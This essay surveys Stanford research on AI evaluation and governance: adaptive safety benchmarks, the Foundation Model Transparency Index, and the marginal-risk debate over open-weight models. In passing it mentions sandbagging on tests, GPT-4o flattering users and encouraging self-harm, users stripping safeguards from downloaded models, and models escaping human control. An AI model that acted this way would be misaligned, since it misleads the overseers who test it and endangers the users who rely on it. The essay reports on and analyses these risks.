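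P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's safety, b is the difficulty of the prompt and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If θ and b are equal, the model replies safely half the time.

Statisticians measure how much information a prompt gives about a model as a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a safe reply. This is highest when the result is hardest to predict. Take a model with θ = 2 and two prompts with a = 1. On a prompt with b = 2, the chance of a safe reply is 50% and the information is 0.25. On a blunt request with b = −3, the chance is 99.3% and the information is less than 0.007. About 38 such requests would give as much information as the one difficult prompt.

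An adaptive test uses this to save time. After each reply, a program updates its estimate of θ and chooses the prompt that would reveal the most about a model at that level. Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six safety benchmarks, checking the results on models they had not used to estimate the difficulties. The adaptive test cut the number of prompts by at least 80% wherever it could closely reproduce the full ranking. On AIR-Bench it cut up to 99.9%, leaving about six of the 5,694 prompts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study of 192 models with contributors from the UK AI Security Institute, found that about ten prompts were enough for several benchmarks. The study also reports that the method can detect simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

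Testers usually estimate a question's difficulty from the replies of many earlier models. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, a 2025 paper that used HELM, Truong, Liang, Koyejo and others trained a model to predict difficulty from the question's text, so that testers can add new questions without first trying them on dozens of models.

Zhang and colleagues, also at Stanford, used item response theory to find out why models fail in some languages. They sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 versions of commercial models, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million replies. They repeated each prompt because a simulation had shown that single replies would be noisy. With one reply per prompt, the main pattern in the data accounted for 24% of the variation, compared with 73% with ten. Their formula has separate terms for the model, the request, the language and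 any extra difficulty a request has in one language only.

Earlier studies had found that safeguards are weakest in languages with little training data, such as Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 versions, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, failed most often in English. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the extra difficulties, although native speakers traced a few of the largest to serious mistranslations. The team also found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others. This seems to contradict Desai and colleagues, but they found disagreements between separate benchmarks, while Zhang's team used one set of requests and one way of scoring.

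A short adaptive test reproduces the ranking of the full benchmark, along with any faults in it. If BBQ, which is meant to measure bias, actually measures reasoning, a few well-chosen BBQ questions will also measure reasoning, with less computation. Truong and Koyejo acknowledge in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their textbook AIMS, that no purely statistical procedure can establish whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to.

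Six prompts also cannot cover 314 kinds of risk. A tester could repeat each prompt more than 900 times for the cost of one full run of AIR-Bench, which would give a good chance of catching a failure that occurs 1% of the time. But the test would not directly measure the other 308 or more risks, and a regulator who wants to know whether a model breaks a particular rule would still need the prompts for that rule.

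## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

While HELM tests models, CRFM's other well-known project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores the companies that make them. Its researchers, from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley, check whether a company tells the public such things as what data it trained its model on, which risks it tested for and who uses the model, but they do not test whether the model is safe.

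### Why disclosure might make AI safer

The argument for the index is that disclosure lets people outside a company find problems and press for changes. Suppose a company says its new model did well on a safety test. To judge this claim, an outsider needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data, whether anyone independent repeated the test and how much the safeguards reduced the risk. A customer who learns that the answers are bad can choose another model, and a regulator can step in. AI Snake Oil's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, which introduced the index, argued that the public needs this information to keep companies accountable.

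The last step is the least certain. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) acknowledges that organizations often keep bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them.

### How a company earns a point

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, about a company and one flagship model. In the latest edition, 34 cover what goes into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model, including its abilities, risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens afterward, such as who uses the model and how the company deals with misuse. Each indicator is worth one point.

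In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for information on each indicator. Since 2024 they have asked companies to submit reports that address all 100 indicators. For the 2025 edition they contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The team wrote reports on six others that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, received no score.

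The team wrote six of the reports itself, using both its own searches and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), on average the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so people checked its findings and decided all the scores.

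Two researchers score each answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then has a week to respond to its scores, although the exchange often continues for longer by email and video call. In 2025 companies clarified or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, to 41.

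One indicator is whether the developer discloses the type and number of chips it used to build the model. In 2024 Meta gave both, reporting 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For its 2025 model, Llama 4, Meta named the chip and gave a total of 7.38 million chip-hours but left out the number of chips, so it got no point. That total could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 100,000 running for three days.

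Another indicator is whether the developer discloses its policy for keeping and deleting users' data. OpenAI earned this point in 2025. Anthropic also had a policy but did not earn the point, because it did not make clear how a deletion request affects models in training or trained later.

A company can sometimes earn a point for information it doesn't have. For example, if it trained its model on rented computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that does.

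### Three editions and a rise to 58

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, for a joint model) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

The researchers kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding a point in 2024, so most of the rise that year came from the new way of collecting answers. Companies could now include previously unpublished information in their reports. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44.

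The eight companies that appeared in both editions all improved, but by very different amounts. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gained 50 points, while OpenAI disclosed almost nothing new and gained one. Some points were easy to earn. For example, several companies scored well on the treatment of data workers by stating that they had not hired any from outside. The average score for access to training data, which is much harder to grant, fell from 20% of the available points to 7%.

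### What the fall to 41 shows

The average score for 2025 is 17 points lower than for 2024, but the researchers had changed most of the indicators. They kept nine the same, reworked 36 and added 55. Many of the reworked indicators are stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation." Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

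The 2025 edition also covered a different set of companies. It added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged only 21.5, and did not include the two highest scorers of 2024. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Reports that the team wrote scored about half as high as those that companies submitted, partly because the team could include only published information. But the companies that did not submit reports also seem to be more secretive. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a model's weights are public, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the companies that did.

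Wan and colleagues make a fairer comparison by looking only at the nine companies in both editions. Seven scored lower in 2025 and two scored higher:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
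| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

These scores average about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, so the fall is about 6 points instead of 17 when the same companies are compared. Some of that fall is due to the stricter indicators. The six companies with scores for all three years averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so as a group they still did better than in 2023.

Mistral, a French company, had the largest fall in score. Its fall is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers assessed a model with open weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and Mistral submitted a report only in 2024. It lost all 15 of its points for disclosing what goes into a model.

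The falls at Meta and OpenAI are better evidence of growing secrecy, because both companies submitted reports in both years. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, as it had for Llama 2. In 2024 OpenAI could cite a detailed account of how it caught people who misused GPT-4 and warned, suspended or banned them. The equivalent document for its 2025 model, o3, had much less on this. OpenAI also stopped naming its cloud provider, which it had given as Microsoft Azure the year before. Some large developers clearly disclosed less than before, but the scores cannot show that the whole industry became 17 points less transparent.

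### IBM's 95 and what other companies hide

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. No other company disclosed its sources of licensed data or described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. IBM also reported that its model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Writer was the only other company to disclose a cost.

IBM, Writer and third-placed AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may well ask where the training data came from before it buys. Someone who uses a chatbot at home is less likely to ask. IBM also followed the researchers' instructions closely, and almost all its answers use the format of the researchers' sample answers.

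According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), companies withhold information year after year about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how the models affect society.

| Subject | Average share of points in 2025 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight of 13 companies earned no points |
| Use | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its model |
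| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much the final training run needed |
| Impact | 29% | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned no points |

Companies were also more open about their models' capabilities than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 published results on capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google was late to publish its documentation for Gemini 2.5. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards work. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlap with its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the overlap has raised the scores.

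Lawsuits explain some of the secrecy. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a company that lists its training data may give future plaintiffs evidence. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Google also cited security, saying that details of its training data could help someone plant harmful material in it and that details of its computing could help attackers copy its methods. These concerns are reasonable for some indicators, but security and disclosure do not always conflict. Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that indicator.

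### The charge that the index distorts transparency

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, published the most detailed criticism a few days after the first edition. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Most researchers consider a project transparent if it releases its model, data and tests for others to examine. By EleutherAI's count, releasing weights and data was worth only 3 of the 100 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model.

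The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from a large research collaboration. It scored 53, and they thought it deserved 85. They found that the index's researchers had missed information in the project's paper, such as who owned the computers. They also counted more than ten indicators that make no sense for a model anyone can download. Its developers, for instance, cannot know how many people use it without spying on them.

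The index's researchers replied that releasing weights earns points on six indicators, not one. The critics answered that GPT-4 had earned points on five of those six even though its weights were closed. The researchers also said they would give a point to any developer that states it does not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unfair to penalize a research project for not denying something it obviously does not do.

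The critics seem right that some indicators do not apply, but they were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. An open project could also do well on the original indicators. StarCoder, another open model that Hugging Face helped develop, scored 85 points in 2024, when its developers answered the questions themselves.

The 2025 edition addresses some of these complaints. It covers only companies, and the researchers count a test as reproducible only if the developer publishes its code and prompts. Nathan Lambert, one of the critics, reviewed the new indicators. But releasing the weights still earns one point, the same as having terms of use, which every company has.

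### Equal points for unequal questions

The index weights its indicators equally, so a company could have failed all 22 of the 2025 indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring after release and still scored 78, enough for second place. Writer, the company that came second, earned 40% of the points for disclosure about risks and the same share for disclosure about its model's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% on risks and 80% on safeguards, tying with IBM for the best safeguards result. For a reader concerned mainly with safety, the scores on these parts of the index are more useful than the total.

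Small differences in total score mean little. The two scorers initially disagreed on about 11 of each company's 100 indicators, so Google's two-point lead over Amazon could easily have been reversed. EleutherAI had suggested using such disagreements to calculate error bars, but the researchers publish only the overall rate of agreement.

A point also does not mean that a practice is safe. IBM published seven safety scores for a model, ranging from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. Publishing such results can earn a point whether or not 0.81 is good enough. EleutherAI likened documents about possible harms to a gun company's pamphlets about firearm injuries, which do not make the company more transparent. The comparison is fair for a general essay on the dangers of AI, but less so for test results, which other people can use and sometimes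 check.

The researchers do not audit the answers either. In 2024 Writer reported that it had trained its models on 1,024 chips for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 chip-hours. Running that many chips continuously for 74 days would total about 1.8 million chip-hours, so one of the figures is wrong unless the chips were idle half the time.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They warn that companies may use openness to distract from more serious problems, or learn to score points without sharing anything useful. They also admit that they usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point, and planned to consider a stricter standard. They respond that transparency can help if independent experts, auditors and the people AI affects use it. EleutherAI complained that the first edition had listed such problems and then done little to avoid them.

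The index also has ties to the companies it scores. CRFM and HAI have partnerships with IBM and Google, and Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were already final. Yoav Shoham, who started Stanford's AI Index, was one of AI21 Labs' two contacts for the 2025 edition. The researchers disclose these connections and say the partnerships did not affect the scores. They also publish every company's report, so readers can check the answers point by point.

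### Effects on companies and laws

The best evidence that the index has changed what companies do comes from 2024. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a standard summary of a model's features and limits, for its flagship model during the scoring, and Stability AI made major changes to one of its model cards. Some companies set up internal procedures for answering the questions. But the index was not the only cause, since several companies said they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

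Some of the gains did not last. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, however, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures. Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of this improvement, although the two groups of companies are not the same.

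They also say that lawmakers drew on the first edition for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. Some of the index's influence may come through the people who work on it. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. California has since passed its own transparency law.

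Much of the information these rules require goes to regulators, not the public. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor private disclosure. The index counts only public information, so a company could tell regulators more every year without raising its score. Private disclosure may be better for details that could help an attacker, but customers and independent researchers can't check information they don't see.

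Other evaluators have begun to take their criteria directly from the law. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public agencies, cites the index's falling scores but takes its transparency checklist from the EU code.

The AI Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, the subject companies have been most secretive about. Wan and colleagues matched their 2025 indicators to the EU's template for this summary and predicted that the requirement would raise scores from 2026 onward. CRFM does not appear to have published a 2026 edition yet. In July 2026 its website still showed the December 2025 scores.

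## Open models and the argument from marginal risk

A company can earn a point on the Transparency Index by releasing its model's weights, but some safety researchers think nobody should release the weights of the most capable models. CRFM's researchers have shaped this dispute by asking how much risk an open model adds beyond what already exists, which they call its marginal risk. AI companies have since adopted the idea in their safety policies, sometimes in a form that worries its critics.

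### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

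Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the separate filters that companies use to screen requests and replies, and can often undo the model's refusals with a little retraining. People have published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

CRFM showed early on how cheaply anyone could change a model. In March 2023 its researchers trained the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 instructions and answers that they had generated with an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 and did about as well as the OpenAI model in the team's own small comparison. The team closed its public demo about a week later, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. But the data and code were already public, so anyone with LLaMA's weights, which had leaked that month, could reproduce Alpaca.

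### The benefits, and why weights are not always enough

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the main statement of the Stanford view in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They name five properties of open models that explain both the benefits and the risks: anyone can get the model, customize it and run it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot take it back or see what people do with it.

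Open models let users such as hospitals keep confidential records on their own computers. Researchers can study the model's internal workings and can repeat an experiment years later, which is impossible if a company has retired the model they used. Small firms can build on work they could not afford to do themselves, such as the training of Meta's Llama 2 models, which took 3.3 million hours of chip time, or about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. Open models also let more people decide what a model should refuse to do, a choice that the developer of a closed model makes alone.

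Kapoor and colleagues qualify most of these claims. Open developers usually don't see how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve. Cheaper access to models doesn't increase the small number of companies that make the chips. The developers of major open models tended to score better in the first Transparency Index, but researchers need a model's training data as well as its weights to learn where its biases came from.

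Researchers on Marin, the project that Percy Liang leads, propose experiments in public before they run them, and publish the data, code and failed runs along with the weights. This makes Marin's models far more useful for science than models released as weights alone. But the Marin models of 2025 had 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion for Kimi K2, so they can't replace access to the most capable systems.

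### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modeling, a method from computer security, to judge the risks. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps. The researchers used these steps to grade earlier research, including Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a scammer sends emails tailored to each victim.

| Step | What to ask about phishing | What Hazell's study provided |
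|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would use the model, and how? | Clear: low-skilled scammers have it write personal emails |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm does phishing do without open models? | Partial: examples of successful scams, but no overall estimate |
| 3. Existing defenses | How well do email services and operating systems stop it? | Missing: little on how effective they are |
| 4. Marginal risk | Do open models help scammers get past those defenses? | Missing |
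| 5. Ease of defense | Could defenders adapt to the new emails? | Partial: describes AI-based defenses, but not whether defenders need them |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the answer? | Missing |

A hypothetical example shows why the middle steps matter. Suppose a scammer sends 1,000 emails a week. Filters stop 90% of them, and one in 100 people who receive the rest falls for the scam, which makes one victim a week. With an open model he can send 10,000 equally convincing emails. If the filters still stop 90%, he will have ten victims. If the higher volume triggers the filters to stop 99%, he will still have only one. Researchers can't determine which outcome to expect by showing only that the model can write the emails.

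The answer also depends on what a closed model would have done. If it would have written the same 10,000 emails, then making a model open adds no victims, even in the bad case. Arvind Narayanan, one of the paper's authors, has argued that closed models can't reliably refuse such requests, because the text of a phishing email can be innocent. The harm is in the link or attachment, which the model never receives, and marketers ask for persuasive personal emails all the time. Critics reply that the company running a closed model can also see the account behind an email and thousands of similar requests. They have a point, since a company can close a suspicious account and nobody can do that to a downloaded model. The fourth step calls for evidence such as how often companies actually catch scammers this way.

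### What the earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues graded one study for each of seven kinds of misuse, and only one study completed all six steps. On the fourth step, the studies of phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons provided no evidence of marginal risk, while the studies of voice-cloning scams and sexual images made without consent provided some.

The complete study, on child sexual abuse material, found that less than 1% of the material on forums for sharing it was photorealistic and computer-generated, but that most of this came from the openly available Stable Diffusion image models. It explained that watermarks would not help much because users had already disabled them, and that large numbers of realistic fakes could make it harder for the police to find real children.

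The study on biological weapons showed that an open language model could provide accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. It did not compare this information with what people could find online. RAND and OpenAI each made that comparison in early 2024 and found that the language models of the time did not significantly increase access to the information.

The reviewers included studies whether or not they compared open models with anything, so some of the seven received low grades for omitting a comparison they were not designed to make. A study with a missing step leaves open whether open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues say this themselves, but readers could easily mistake "six of seven studies were incomplete" for a finding that open models are safe.

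In their own analysis of two other cases, they reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both found the same flaw in a short piece of code. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people. Open image models can run on a phone, users can train them on pictures of a particular person, and several real cases had already caused clear harm.

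### From a policy brief to company rules

The argument first reached policymakers in a 2023 HAI brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. In it, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues called marginal risk "the critical question" and described the evidence for it as quite limited. They warned that some proposed laws would burden open developers most. For example, a company held liable for everything people do with its model can monitor a closed model but not an open one. *Science* published a three-page article under the same title in October 2024.

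Meanwhile, President Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for a government report on open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public more than 50 questions, and the researchers released their longer paper a week later, according to Stanford HAI. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA also framed the issue in terms of marginal risk. It recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet, because the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. This was close to what the Stanford group had argued, though it was one of many groups that took part.

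AI companies then applied the idea to their own models, open and closed. By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered risk relative to competitors' models in their frameworks. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

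Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, cite the Stanford paper among the works that spread the idea in AI, but the idea is older. European transport rules, for example, include a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as what already exists. Williams and colleagues find the comparison with competitors unusual. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

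### How small increases add up

Suppose each new model adds 2% to the risk of the model before it, and every developer considers 2% acceptable.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2% | 2% |
| 10th | 2% | 22% |
| 21st | 2% | 52% |
| 35th | 2% | 100% |
| 100th | 2% | 624% |

The risk doubles after 35 releases. If ten companies each release four models a year, that takes less than 11 months. A society that would tolerate a 50% increase would pass its limit at the 21st release, but a company that compared that model only with the previous one would see nothing unusual. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all six companies, calls this "risk creep."

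One solution is to keep the starting point fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is what people could do with, say, the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used, and urged them to specify it and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's 2025 policy used both. Under it, the company measured a model's dangers against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

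If someone has already released a model that helps with phishing, a second model of the same ability will look just as bad against a fixed 2023 baseline, even though withholding it would protect almost nobody. The post-AI baseline is better for deciding whether one release would make things worse, and the pre-AI baseline is better for judging whether total risk has grown too large. If a developer reports only the post-AI comparison, someone else has to judge the total risk, and it is not currently clear who would. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that companies were still using different baselines.

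### When a competitor is the baseline

Even a single comparison with a competitor can go wrong, because a company would need to know how capable the other model is and how well its safeguards work. Companies find both hard to establish even for their own models. Williams and colleagues add that matching a careless competitor leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals already know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together.

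Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use a model. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, a second company that lowers its standards to match will endanger its own users as well. Each additional model also adds to the risk of losing control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%.

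Meta's policy shows another difficulty. It counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two models could each make an attack possible, neither would qualify, because the attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

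The AI researcher David Krueger rejects this approach for risks on this scale. He argues that if a laboratory's poor security gave it a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, nobody would excuse it because another laboratory was just as careless. A developer can also make any increase look small by taking smaller steps. Krueger first argued that, with only three to ten leading developers, each must account for at least a tenth or so of the total risk. He then accepted that this was too simple, because several developers might cause the same catastrophe.

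The correction makes the wider problem worse. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster that can only happen once. The total risk is 99.9%, and it falls to 99.8% if one developer stops. All ten could truthfully say that their marginal risk was a tenth of a percentage point while disaster was almost certain. Only an agreement among them, or a law, would make much difference, and a rule that lets each company consider only its own marginal risk gives it little reason to seek either.

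This criticism applies more to the companies than to the Stanford paper, which was about the misuse of open models and explicitly excluded AI takeover scenarios. The paper also never proposed that a company lower its safeguards because a competitor had. But its method does not include a limit on total risk either, so it does not rule out this use.

### Who should have to prove what

Other critics object that the argument puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk of AI. When evidence is scarce, such a rule favors release by default. This is a particular problem for open weights, because a released model cannot be recalled if evidence of risk emerges later.

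Kapoor and colleagues are more careful than Casado, but they lean the same way. They recommend that policymakers consider further measures once research has reduced the uncertainty, if it shows that the marginal risks are significant. They are less strict about benefits than about risks. They grade seven studies of risk and none of benefits, although they admit the economic benefits are "largely undocumented."

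The framework's proponents have answered some of these criticisms. Kapoor has said that "marginal" does not mean small, and that the framework is meant to get people to assess risks in advance. They acknowledge in the paper that the framework cannot decide whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also argue that critics tend to assume closed models are safe, even though users regularly get around their safeguards. These are fair replies, but they do not settle what to do while the evidence is incomplete. It seems reasonable to ask more of developers as their models become more capable, because developers can run tests before release that nobody else can. But requiring proof of no added risk would stop nearly every release, including harmless ones.

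### Open models a few months behind

The evidence from 2024 concerned much weaker models than today's. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The real gap may be somewhat larger, since closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) points out.

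A lag of this size gives defenders perhaps half a year to prepare after a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, before people can download something similar. But the lag also makes the comparison with closed models misleading, because an open model may be no more capable than a closed one from six months earlier, but its developer can't watch for misuse or block accounts.

OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers acted as a well-funded attacker would, training the model to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological weapons and hacking. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It was slightly better at biology than other open models but did not substantially advance what was available. This was a good use of marginal risk, because the team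 tested what an attacker could turn the model into. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and comparing new models with existing open ones allows risk to rise gradually.

The most detailed advice for open developers now comes from China. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend such worst-case tests before every release of a model near the frontier, stricter danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and regular checks on whether small increases in risk have added up. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's measure of cyber capabilities. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The "low" cyber risk of 2024 would not have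 warranted this much caution. Now that the weights are public, the staged release no longer limits who can use the model.

Some protection may survive a model's release. Casper and colleagues, who include Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman from the 2024 paper, describe experiments in which developers removed dangerous biology from the training data. In one case the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Models trained this way resist later tampering much better than models trained to forget the material. Tse and colleagues report that in some tests, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the forgetting. But one version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss, and a user can still give a filtered model the missing documents. It is also unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because the knowledge needed to fix a security flaw is generally enough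 to exploit it.

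## How HAI tries to inform lawmakers

HAI has written many briefs for policymakers, including the 2023 brief that presented the marginal risk argument to policymakers in Washington. In the 2024–25 academic year, it published nine policy briefs, two issue briefs and two white papers, and answered four federal requests for comment (Stanford HAI, 2025). It also trained thousands of federal, state and local officials through the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for US agencies. Another 1,234 officials from 80 countries took a free online course.

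HAI's scholars also speak to lawmakers directly. Fei-Fei Li has testified before the Senate and the House, and both she and the computer scientist Yejin Choi have briefed the United Nations Security Council. Rob Reich spent 2024–25 as a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal office.

### Three days at Stanford

HAI's best-known policy program is the Congressional Boot Camp on AI, which brings congressional staff to campus for three days each August. HAI pays for their flights, hotel, meals and local transport. It wants mid-level and senior staff with permanent jobs, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*. Staffers are a sensible audience because they draft much of the legislation and brief the members who vote on it.

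HAI counts 2022 as the boot camp's first year. But Stanford had taught congressional staff about cybersecurity since 2014 and held an earlier AI camp in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*.

| Year | Staffers | Democratic offices | Republican offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| 2023 | 32 | 15 | 16 |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 |
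| 2025 | 15 from the House, plus an unknown number from the Senate | 5 | 5 |
| 2026 | 24 listed in the program | 11 | 10 |

The first three rows come from LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024), which used travel disclosures. The 2025 row comes from the participant list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025). The last row comes from the program, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The party columns leave out committee staff in 2025 and 2026, and one person in each of 2023 and 2024. HAI's own figure for the first camp is slightly higher, at 26.

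The 2026 program had 15 sessions, on subjects such as data, chips, health care, schools, energy, national security and AI agents. One hour was about safety, with Mykel Kochenderfer and Sanmi Koyejo as speakers. The examples in the session description are driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft. Another hour covered governance, with Reich, Rishi Bommasani and Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers accountable. The 2024 and 2025 programs included a three-hour simulation in which staffers acted as the National Security Council during a crisis involving AI.

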